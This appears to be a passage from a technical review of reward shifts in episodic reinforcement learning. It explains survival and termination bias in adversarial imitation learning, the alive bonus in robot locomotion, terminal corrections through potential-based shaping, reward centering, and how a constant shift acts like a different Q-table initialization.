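Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should count as death, and know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. Some probability may be missing only because some hypotheses stop making predictions. In their alternative interpretation, the missing probability represents ignorance about how the history continues, and the agent's belief becomes a set of probability distributions that each add up to 1 over endless histories. If the agent judged every policy by the worst distribution in the set, adding a constant to every reward would raise the value of all policies equally. The switch from avoiding death to seeking it therefore depends on the assumption that histories can stop and that stopping is worth 0, which is true in an ordinary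 episodic task.

### Learned rewards with a fixed sign

Much of the experimental evidence comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a given reward. In one family of methods, which began with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert and not from the agent. The reward increases with D, so the agent learns to behave like the expert.

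Two common formulas for the reward are −ln(1 − D), which is never negative, and ln D, which is never positive. Both include a nearly constant amount per step. For example, an untrained discriminator that outputs D = 0.5 for everything gives the agent about 0.69 per step under the first formula and about −0.69 under the second, whatever the agent does. After the episode ends, the agent gets 0.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this as a source of bias and illustrated it with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An agent could instead go from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal.

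Suppose the discriminator is as accurate as possible for this looping agent. Half of the expert's moves go from 1 to 2, and so do half of the agent's, so D = 1/2 for that move. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never makes the move back, so D = 0. With the positive formula, the rewards are:

- 0.693 for moving from 1 to 2;
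- 1.099 for moving from 2 to the goal;
- 0 for moving back from 2 to 1.

(The paper gives 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies all the rewards by the same number, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

With γ = 0.99, the expert's path is worth 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099, or about 1.78. One extra loop raises the total to about 2.44, and looping forever is worth about 34.8. The expert's path would beat one extra loop only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were below about 0.022, roughly a thirtieth of its actual size. With the actual rewards, the expert's path is best only if γ is below about 0.73.

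The example keeps the discriminator fixed, whereas in training it changes along with the agent. If the agent looped for ever, only the expert would ever move to the goal, and the reward for that move would grow without limit. The example therefore shows that the expert's behaviour is hard to maintain, but not that training ends in an endless loop. If the agent copied the expert perfectly, both of the expert's moves would have D = 1/2 and earn 0.693. If moving back still earned about 0, looping would give a higher return than copying the expert for any γ above 0.618.

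Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the 0 after termination with a learned reward. They added an absorbing state to the end of every finished expert and agent episode, and marked it with an extra input to the discriminator. The discriminator could then learn whether reaching the end was typical of the expert. If it was, the absorbing state earned a high reward, which gave the agent an incentive to end the episode. They also tried computing the total reward after the end with a formula, but found this much less stable than letting the agent learn it by bootstrapping.

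In their experiments, a constant reward alone was enough to train a hopping robot to roughly a third of the expert's score. They fixed the discriminator at D = 0.5 and used the positive formula, so the agent received the same reward on every step until it fell. It had no demonstrations and no information about how well it hopped, but it scored about 1,000 and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on this robot is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned to imitate.

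The same positive formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few steps as possible, or push one block next to another. The agent had 600 human demonstrations, but it failed completely without special treatment of the end of an episode. With a learned reward for the absorbing state, it soon learned to imitate the demonstrations. The full method also reused old experience, which separately reduced the interaction it needed by a factor of about ten on average.

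A third formula, ln D − ln(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem by itself. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. The agent then often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

### Survival bias and termination bias

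In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) studied tasks that can end in more than one way. They called the pull of positive rewards towards longer episodes "survival bias" and the pull of negative rewards towards shorter ones "termination bias".

Their analysis assumes a perfect discriminator that gives R for an expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal earns R by finishing. It can instead alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one, which earns 0, γR, 0, γ³R and so on, for a total of γR/(1 − γ²). This total is at least R when γ is about 0.618 or more. With γ = 0.99, looping earns about 50 times as much as finishing.

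If wrong actions earn −R instead of 0, the loop is worth −R/(1 + γ), and finishing is always better. Jena and colleagues therefore recommended the formula that gives both positive and negative rewards, which they called neutral. Their argument depends on a perfect discriminator, but early in training the real one is far from balanced.

The formulas were tested on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode can end only at the goal or at a time limit. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates over 60 test episodes per task, from three training runs.

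| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, −ln(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| constant, about 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| negative, ln D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| constant, about −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| neutral, ln D − ln(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

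With the positive formula, episodes always ran to the time limit, as expected from survival bias. Constant rewards test the bias most directly because they carry no information from the expert. A constant of −0.69 was enough to solve Empty every time, since reaching the goal was the only way to stop the losses. In GoToDoor, it led the agent to the nearest door, which was the red one in 38% of test episodes. The negative formula did much better there than the constant, so the agent was clearly learning something from the discriminator, but episodes were shorter and less successful than with the neutral formula.

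The learned absorbing-state reward did poorly where episodes could end in several ways. Jena and colleagues explain that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. If the expert always finishes, that state earns a high reward, and an agent that opens the wrong door gets it too. Their version of the method used a different learning algorithm from the original, which may explain part of the gap. The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain because each task had only three training runs.

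### Later tests

The neutral formula was not a general solution. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight formulas on six control tasks. The table shows five of the formulas, with scores scaled so that about 0 is a failure and about 1 matches the expert.

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
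| positive, −ln(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| negative, ln D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| neutral | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| D itself, from 0 to 1 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| e to the power D, from 1 to 2.72 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

In the first four tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls. HalfCheetah and Reacher have episodes of fixed length, and all five formulas work about equally well on them, as the theory predicts.

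The last two rows are close to a direct test of a positive shift, because e^D is similar to D + 1, although it rises more steeply. D worked in all four falling tasks, but e^D, which has a higher minimum, failed on Ant and did badly on Walker2d. A positive constant can therefore hurt even where longer episodes are better. Wang suspects that a reward of at least 1 for obviously wrong behaviour disrupts early training.

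Wang concluded that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought. But none of the six tasks rewards the agent for ending the episode quickly, so they were unlikely to reveal this bias. The results also depended on the learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, the neutral formula did well with one of the two algorithms Wang tried and poorly with the other, while the negative formula failed with both.

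*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) separated the constant's effect from real imitation in a much larger experiment, training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. In five of the tasks, episodes varied in length and better behaviour made them longer. The positive formula did much better than the others on those five, but its advantage disappeared when an explicit absorbing state was added. Orsini and colleagues concluded that the advantage had come largely from the bias towards long episodes, and they called the absorbing state crucial when episode lengths vary. This fits Wang's results, since the positive formula encouraged the right behaviour on every task where falling ended the episode. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) also notes that a constant reward can outperform a learned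 one in some environments.

The problem also affects methods that learn Q-values from demonstrations without a separate reward network. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) traced part of an earlier method's instability to the assumption that absorbing states give a reward of 0. Their version, which drops that assumption, outperformed the best existing methods, particularly on tasks with absorbing states. *RAPID* (2025) uses this version to train drones for fast flight, where episodes often end at a goal or in a collision.

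Some recent work deliberately uses a constant to set the direction of the bias. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson et al., 2026) describes fine-tuning robot arms on tasks that end on success. Positive learned rewards made it worthwhile to keep the episode going, so the researchers subtracted the maximum reward from every reward to make them all negative. For the standard reinforcement learning methods in their comparison, they used a reward of −1 per step on some tasks, as in the grid, so that the robot would finish as quickly as possible. Negative rewards suit tasks where success is the only way to end an episode. If dropping an object also ended the episode, a large enough negative constant would make dropping it attractive.

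### The alive bonus in walking robots

Designers of walking tasks often add a positive constant to the reward. In OpenAI Gym's Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, the robot receives a fixed "alive bonus" on every step until it falls. The bonus is 5 in Humanoid, so a robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes how this bonus interfered with a simple method that makes small random changes to a policy and moves towards the changes that bring a higher total reward. With the bonus, the method found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. To discover walking, it had to pass through policies that moved and fell early, and these had a lower total reward because they collected less of the bonus.

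Suppose one policy stands still for 1,000 steps, and another earns 3 per step for moving forward but falls after 200 steps. Ignoring the effort penalty, standing earns 5,000 with the bonus of 5 per step, and moving earns 8 × 200 = 1,600. Without the bonus, standing earns 0 and moving earns 600. Moving becomes the better policy once we subtract more than 4.25 per step, which is standing's lead of 3,400 divided by its 800 extra steps.

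Even with the bonus, standing still was not the best policy, because a robot that walks for 1,000 steps also collects the reward for moving. The search went wrong because it had to pass through poor policies, and the constant changed their ranking.

The paper therefore subtracted the bonus during training and kept the default reward for evaluation. It also raised the success threshold in Humanoid to 6,000, because the earlier thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 were weak evidence of walking. A robot that stands still easily passes 2,500, and one that stands for most of the episode and falls forward at the end can earn more than 5,000. The improved version of the method reached 6,000 after an average of 142,600 episodes.

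Removing the bonus can also be risky, because the best policy may then be one that falls early. Without the bonus, a robot that earns 5 per step and falls after 500 steps beats one that earns 2 per step for all 1,000 steps, by 2,500 to 2,000. With a bonus of 5 per step, the second robot wins by 7,000 to 5,000. The paper suggests that the designers probably added the bonus to help policies that choose their actions partly at random, since the randomness keeps the robot moving anyway.

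## How can rewards be shifted without changing an episodic task?

Adding a constant c to every reward changes an episodic task because the agent stops collecting c when the episode ends. The fix is to add all the constants it would have collected afterwards to the reward on the last step.

### Correcting the last transition

Suppose the agent also receives c on every step in the absorbing state, for ever. Every policy then collects c without end, so every return rises by c/(1 − γ), as in a continuing task. A program doesn't need to simulate those endless steps, because their total is known in advance. Counted from the last real transition, the constants are worth

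c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

The first c belongs to the transition itself and the rest to the absorbing state. The corrected shift therefore has two cases:

- r becomes r + c, if the transition does not end the episode;
- r becomes r + c/(1 − γ), if it does.

In an episode of N steps, the first N − 1 steps add c(1 − γᴺ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) to the return, and the last step adds γᴺ⁻¹c/(1 − γ). The two amounts sum to c/(1 − γ), which doesn't depend on N.

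In the finish-or-wait task with γ = 0.9 and c = 1, finishing now pays 1 + 10 = 11:

| Policy | No shift | Plain shift | Corrected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| finish at once | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| wait once, then finish | 0.9 | 2.8 | 10.9 |
| wait for ever | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The corrected shift adds 10 to each return, so finishing at once keeps its lead of 1 over waiting for ever.

In Q-learning, the same correction amounts to giving the terminal state a value of c/(1 − γ) instead of 0. The target for the last move is then r + c + γc/(1 − γ), which equals r + c/(1 − γ).

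### A step penalty and a goal reward can define the same task

In the grid with −1 per step, adding 1 to every reward made every return 0. With the correction, the step that reaches the goal has a reward of −1 + 1/(1 − γ) = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9, and all other steps still have a reward of 0. The return is now 5.31 for the six-step route, 3.49 for the ten-step detour and 0 for circling forever, each 10 more than before the shift.

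Dividing every reward by 9 gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. So a penalty of 1 per step and a single reward at the goal rank all policies in the same order, if both tasks use the same γ below 1 and reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode. If falling into lava also ended the episode, the corrected shift would give a reward of 9 for that too. This would preserve a flaw of the original task, which penalizes a quick death no more than an equally quick arrival at the goal.

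### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

The correction is a special case of potential-based shaping, which adds the term introduced earlier, with any function Φ of the state as the potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra rewards over three steps, with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

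In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, the potentials of the states between the first and last cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, the first term shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the extra rewards change every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Ng and colleagues note that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal.

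The theorem also has a converse, which Parr (2024) explains in *Shaping*: any extra reward of another form changes the optimal policy in at least one task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this doesn't mean other extra rewards always do harm. For example, adding 0.1 to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged in the finish-or-wait task with γ = 0.9, but one can only tell this by knowing the task.

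Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures to extra rewards that did not come from a potential. In one, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a result in 1975 similar to Ng and colleagues' finding that adding F is safe, and their 1999 paper added the partial converse.

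A constant shift still corresponds to a potential of −c/(1 − γ), except that terminal states have a potential of 0. On the last step, F therefore equals 0 + c/(1 − γ), which is exactly the correction. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use this link to criticise *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. That paper adds the same constant to every reward without the terminal condition, so its shift can change the optimal policy in tasks that end.

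### Why the potential must be zero at the end

In an episode of N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. It depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent's actions influence both.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which shaping changes the optimal choice between two terminal states. The agent starts from a state with potential 0. The first terminal state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second is better under the original rewards, but shaping changes the rewards to 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The first then has the higher reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 for the first and 109 for the second.

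Grześ had earlier proposed setting the extra reward on the final transition to 0. This fails because the states just before the exits can have different potentials, which leaves the same problem one step earlier. Setting the potential of the terminal state to 0 works because the final transition then adds −Φ(s), which cancels the potential the agent has built up on the way.

A plain reward shift makes the same mistake with a constant potential. If Φ is −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including the terminal ones, the total extra reward is

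γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

This is c times the discounted episode length, as in the earlier calculation. Every exit has the same potential here, so the shift does not favour one exit over another that takes equally long to reach.

Sources disagree about time limits. Grześ treats the state at a cut-off as terminal and sets its potential to 0, and Müller and Kudenko do the same. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the usual potential there. Which choice is right depends on how the learner handles the cut-off:

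- If it bootstraps from the last state, as it should after a truncation, the transition should carry only r + c. The next state's value already includes the later constants, and adding the terminal correction would count them twice. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the target would be 9 too high.
- If it simply adds up rewards until the cut-off, it needs the correction to keep all returns comparable. The error from leaving it out shrinks as episodes get longer. With the 324-step limit and γ = 0.99 used by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, it is about 4% of the full shift.

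*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks where only reaching the goal earns a reward. If terminal states have zero potential, all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. In the hope of faster learning, the paper lets terminal states keep their potentials instead of setting them to zero, which gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. This makes sense when the potential measures progress. A constant contains no information about progress, so leaving out its correction only adds a preference for shorter or longer episodes.

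### Why the repair needs discounting

When γ = 1, the correction c/(1 − γ) divides by zero, and no other bonus can replace it. Without discounting, the six-step route across the grid is worth −6 and a ten-step detour is worth −10. Adding 1 to every reward makes both worth 0. If both routes enter the goal from the same square, a bonus K for that last move makes both worth K, so no value of K restores the shorter route's advantage of 4.

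A more general proof uses loops. Parr notes that, without discounting, the extra rewards from a potential must add up to 0 around any loop, because the agent ends where it began. A reward shift adds kc around a loop of k steps, such as 2c for stepping left and then right in the grid, so no potential can produce the shift unless c is 0.

With discounting, an agent that loops still collects the constant at each step, but it also delays the final bonus. At γ = 0.9 and c = 1, a two-step loop adds 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to the return. It also reduces the present value of the final bonus from 10 to 8.1, so the two effects cancel. Without discounting, delay doesn't reduce the bonus's value, so nothing offsets the gain from looping.

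One could instead subtract c from the final reward once for each earlier step. That would restore the original totals, but the final reward would depend on how many steps had passed, so the agent's state would have to include a step counter.

Fixed-length episodes avoid the problem because their state includes the remaining time, so the agent never returns to the same state. Without discounting, a potential of −c times the number of steps left makes F equal c on every step, including the last. This potential is already 0 at the end of the episode, so adding c to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged in these tasks.

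### Learning the constant during training

The constant c can also be estimated during learning instead of chosen in advance. Reward centering, which was developed for continuing tasks, subtracts a running estimate b of the average reward from each reward. De Asis and colleagues extended it to episodic tasks with the same terminal correction. Their method corresponds to c = −b, so the terminal state has a value of −b/(1 − γ).

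In their version of Q-learning, the error δ after each step is

- δ = r − b/(1 − γ) − Q(s, a), if the episode terminated;
- δ = r − b + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), otherwise.

The agent then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to b, where η controls how fast b changes compared with the table.

The theorem on potentials assumes a fixed Φ, but b changes throughout training. De Asis and colleagues therefore also describe the method in another way, which doesn't rely on a fixed potential. Suppose the agent's estimate of a value is the sum of a table entry and one number B that all states and actions share. If we substitute this sum into the ordinary Q-learning error, the result is

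r + γ[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + B] − [Q(s, a) + B] = r − (1 − γ)B + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This is the centered error with b = (1 − γ)B. At termination, the next state's total value is 0, so the error is r − B − Q(s, a), which also matches the centered error. Learning b is therefore equivalent to learning one shared bias unit with a suitably rescaled step size. A standard deep Q-network has a separate bias for each action in its last layer instead of one shared bias.

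The bias-unit version also works at γ = 1, provided that episodes finish. The term (1 − γ)B is then zero, so the agent leaves ordinary rewards unchanged and subtracts B only on the last step. This changes every episode's return by the same amount, and it doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, which applies to per-step shifts. If an episode can continue forever, the subtraction can change which policy is best. In an undiscounted finish-or-wait task with B fixed at 2, finishing would have a return of −1 and waiting forever a return of 0, so waiting would be better.

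Two convergence theorems support the method for an agent that evaluates one fixed policy and estimates each value as a weighted sum of state features. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the weights and b converge with probability 1 to a unique solution. The first theorem covers γ below 1, and the second covers episodes without discounting, where the fixed value of 0 at termination stops the estimates from drifting.

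The theorems don't cover neural networks or the maximum over actions in Q-learning. They also require that the features alone cannot reproduce the shared offset. De Asis and colleagues say their analysis includes ordinary tables, but a table with one entry per state fails this condition, because raising every entry by the same amount has the same effect as raising B. In that case, only the sum of each entry and the offset is uniquely determined.

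In the tabular case, each update adds αδ to one entry and ηαδ to the shared offset b. If b and all entries start at 0, b therefore always equals η times the sum of the entries, so a larger η moves more of the values into b.

### Where centering helped and where it did not

De Asis and colleagues compared centered and uncentered versions of tabular Q-learning, Stream Q(λ), and Stream AC(λ). The two Stream algorithms train neural networks on each transition as it arrives, then discard that transition. MinAtar is a set of simplified Atari games, and MuJoCo is a physics simulator for robots.

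| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Effect of centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 grid, −1 per step | Q-learning | 100 | much faster learning |
| 10×10 grid, 1 at the goal | Q-learning | 100 | about the same |
| MinAtar: Asterix, Freeway, Seaquest, SpaceInvaders | Stream Q(λ) | 30 | better |
| MinAtar: Breakout | Stream Q(λ) | 30 | about the same |
| MuJoCo: Ant, HalfCheetah | Stream AC(λ) | 30 | considerably better |
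| MuJoCo: Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d | Stream AC(λ) | 30 | no worse |
| Reacher, −1 per step, two difficulty levels | Stream AC(λ) | 30 | significantly better |

The two grids used γ = 0.9, which makes them the step-penalty and goal-reward versions of one task. Both algorithms finished fewer episodes with the goal reward, and centering helped only with the step penalty. These differences must come from the learning process, since the two versions rank all policies identically. De Asis and colleagues had expected centering to help more with the step penalty, because the values there are further from their starting point. They also suggest that finding the goal may have been the main obstacle in the goal-reward grid.

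The Reacher task was built to test this explanation. A simulated arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 on every step. In the harder version, a smaller target made episodes longer and the values more negative. Centering helped in both versions. In MuJoCo, the gains came on Ant and HalfCheetah, the two robots with the largest returns, which also fits this explanation.

PopArt, an existing method that rescales and centers a network's outputs, was less consistent on the MinAtar games and produced no significant gain on the MuJoCo robots.

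The experiments provide less evidence about the terminal correction because they compare corrected centering with no centering, but not with centering that omits the correction. HalfCheetah's episodes also have a fixed length, so its gain is evidence for centering but not for the correction.

Centering adds another step size, η, to tune. In the grids, De Asis and colleagues tried ten values of α for plain Q-learning, and combined α with nine values of η for the centered version. The best η was 0.001 with the step penalty and 0.0001 with the goal reward. The latter was the smallest value they tried, and so the closest to no centering. For the neural networks, they tried six values of η between 0.01 and 1,000 and reported the best. After this tuning, centering never did worse than the base algorithm, but someone who picks a single η in advance can't count on the same result.

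### A rare and large target

The drawback of the correction is its size. At γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the last transition gets an extra 100 in reward, while every other transition gets an extra 1. If episodes last 200 steps, only one transition in 200 contains this large reward, so a random batch of 32 transitions from memory has about a 15% chance of including one.

When it does, an untrained network with outputs near 0 has an error of about 100 on that transition and about 1 on the others. Deep Q-learning squares the errors, so that transition contributes about 10,000 times as much to the loss as an ordinary one. The imbalance affects the early updates and fades once the network has learned that all states are worth roughly 100 more than before. Kostrikov and colleagues had a similar problem with their formula for the total reward after the end.

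The correction also adds the same amount to the reward for good and bad endings. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1 and falling into lava earns 0. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, these rewards become 101 and 100. An agent that has learned the value of staying alive still avoids the lava, but an agent early in training gets a large reward for ending the episode in any way. With a negative c, every ending looks bad at first, including the goal. Müller and Kudenko warn of both effects and consider shifted potentials less suitable for tasks where the difference between terminal states matters.

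An experiment by Khabibullaev and Dandekar shows a similar effect, though with potentials that vary from state to state. Their agent could see only nearby squares and had to cross a 9×9 grid through the only gap in a line of lava. It learned with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. One potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Because the terminal potential is 0, stepping into lava halfway to the goal earned an extra 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

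With a 7×7 view, the agent died in 53% of its episodes during the first 500,000 steps, compared with 23% without shaping. With a 5×5 view, the figures were 58% and 19%. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava also raised the death rate, to 29% with the 7×7 view and 43% with the 5×5 view, but agents trained with it learned faster than those without shaping. The path distance led them to the gap, which a constant could not do.

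Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a change very close to a corrected reward shift. On a similar grid with a wall instead of lava, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential and a 5×5 view got stuck in loops and never learned. That potential gave the agent a small bonus on most steps even when it stood still, which seemed a likely cause, so they added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state. This subtracts 0.01 from the reward on each ordinary step and 1 on the last step, which is a corrected shift with c = −0.01.

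The shift turned the bonus for standing still into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned, while all 10 runs without shaping learned. It also removed most of the reward for reaching the goal, cutting the reward on the last step of a 20-step route from about 1.03 to about 0.03. After 500,000 steps, 5 of the 10 shifted runs still succeeded in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with 3 of the 10 unshifted ones. Ten runs are too few to show that the shift slowed learning, and the training code also rescaled the rewards, which may have altered the effect.

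## Why does the constant change exploration?

The step-penalty and goal-reward versions of the grid differ only by a corrected shift and a change of scale, but an agent whose table starts at 0 behaves differently in them. With the step penalty, the estimate for each move it tries drops below those of the untried moves, so it tries those next. With the goal reward, every estimate stays at 0 until the agent reaches the goal, so it wanders at random until then. Early in training, most of the estimates an agent compares are still at their initial values, and a reward shift changes how the estimates learned from experience compare with those values.

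### A shift is equivalent to a different starting table

Two Q-learning agents are learning a task that never ends. Agent A learns from the shifted rewards r + c, and its Q-table starts at 0. Agent B learns from the original rewards r, and its Q-table starts at −k, where k = c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, B's entries all start at −10. If both agents go through the same steps, every entry in A's table stays exactly k above the matching entry in B's.

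The proof is by induction. The claim is true at the start, because 0 = −k + k. Suppose it is true before some update. A's error is then

r + c + γ maxₐ′ Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)

= r + c + γ maxₐ′ Q_B(s′, a′) + γk − Q_B(s, a) − k

= r + γ maxₐ′ Q_B(s′, a′) − Q_B(s, a)

The constants cancel because c + γk = k. The last line is B's error, so both agents add the same amount to the same entry, and the gap is still k.

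Given the same random numbers, A and B make the same choices throughout training if those choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, because adding k to every Q-value leaves the differences unchanged. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, calls such policies advantage-based. They include the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the largest Q-value; ε-greedy, which picks a random action with small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise; and softmax, which gives actions with larger Q-values a higher probability.

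A rule that picks actions in proportion to their Q-values would break the equivalence. Q-values of 1 and 3 would give probabilities of 25% and 75%, but adding 10 to both would change these to 46% and 54%.

Wiewiora proved the general result that learning with potential-based shaping from a potential Φ produces the same updates as learning without shaping from a table whose entries start higher by Φ(s). A constant shift is the case Φ = −c/(1 − γ). The result also covers Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next. For tasks with a table, Wiewiora advised setting the starting values directly and leaving the rewards unchanged.

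In tasks that end, the equivalence holds only with the terminal correction. The correction makes the last reward r + k, so A's error on that step is r + k − (Q_B + k) = r − Q_B, which matches B's. With the plain shift, A's error on the last step is too low by γk. A plain shift is equivalent to starting B's table at −k and fixing the terminal state's value at −k. Experience gradually replaces the starting entries, but the terminal value never changes. A plain shift can therefore change the optimal policy permanently, whereas a corrected shift changes only how the agent learns it.

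*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* applies the same idea to neural networks, where a positive shift acts like a lower starting value.

### Why the first action gets repeated or dropped

Suppose every entry still has its starting value q, and the agent takes a non-terminal step with reward r. The target is r + γq, so the updated entry rises if r is greater than (1 − γ)q and falls if r is smaller. Müller and Kudenko use this condition to analyse early exploration. If the table starts at 0, the entry rises when the reward is positive and falls when it is negative.

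If all rewards are positive and the value table starts at 0, the estimated value of the first action an agent tries in a state rises above 0 and stays there, because every later target is positive too. The untried actions still have estimates of 0, so a greedy agent never tries them. This initialisation is pessimistic because the true values are all above 0.

If all rewards are negative and value estimates start at 0, an action's estimate drops below 0 once the agent tries it and stays there. Untried actions still have estimates of 0, so a greedy agent tries every action in a state once before it repeats any. This is optimistic initialisation, because the initial estimates are higher than all the true values.

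Suppose a machine has two levers and the task never ends. The left lever gives a reward of 0 and the right one 0.5. There is only one state, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, and both entries start at 0. The agent is greedy and tosses a coin when the entries are equal. The coin comes up left, left, right. The table shows which lever the agent pulls, followed by the entries for left and right after the update.

| Step | c = +1 | c = 0 | c = −1 |
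|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left: 0.50, 0 | left: 0, 0 | left: −0.50, 0 |
| 2 | left: 0.98, 0 | left: 0, 0 | right: −0.50, −0.25 |
| 3 | left: 1.43, 0 | right: 0, 0.25 | right: −0.50, −0.49 |
| 4 | left: 1.85, 0 | right: 0, 0.49 | right: −0.50, −0.71 |
| 5 | left: 2.26, 0 | right: 0, 0.71 | left: −0.98, −0.71 |
| 6 | left: 2.65, 0 | right: 0, 0.93 | right: −0.98, −0.93 |

With c = +1, the rewards are 1 and 1.5. The first pull has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, which raises the left entry to 0.5. The second has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, which raises it to 0.975. The agent keeps pulling left forever, and the entry approaches 10. It never learns that pulling right forever would be worth 15.

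With c = −1, the rewards are −1 and −0.5. The first pull lowers the left entry to −0.5, so the agent switches to the right lever. It switches back whenever the right entry falls below the left one, but this happens less often over time because the left entry falls faster per pull. The agent pulls left 14 times, the last time on step 85. After that pull, the left entry is about −5.12, and the right entry never falls below its true value of −5, so the agent keeps pulling right.

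With c = 0, the first two pulls change nothing, and the agent finds the better lever when the coin picks it. This depends on the left lever's reward being exactly 0. If it were 0.1, the agent would get stuck on the left lever even with c = 0.

By the equivalence, setting c = +1 is the same as keeping the original rewards and starting both entries at −10, and setting c = −1 is the same as starting them at +10. The true values are 4.5 and 5.

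According to *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020), every table-based algorithm that provably explores efficiently without learning a model of its environment relies on optimistic starting values. The common practice of shifting rewards until none is negative makes the starting values pessimistic instead.

### How long does it take to find the goal?

Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, showed how large the difference can be when an agent has to find a goal in an unknown environment. They compared the goal-reward representation, which gives a reward only for reaching the goal, with the action-penalty representation, which gives −1 for every action. The two versions of the grid are examples of these representations.

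Koenig (1997) explains in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that, with the goal reward and a Q-table initialized to zeros, Q-learning does no better than a random walk until it first reaches the goal. The average number of steps a random walk needs can grow exponentially with the number of states, n. With the action penalty and the same initial Q-table, the number of steps grows no faster than n³.

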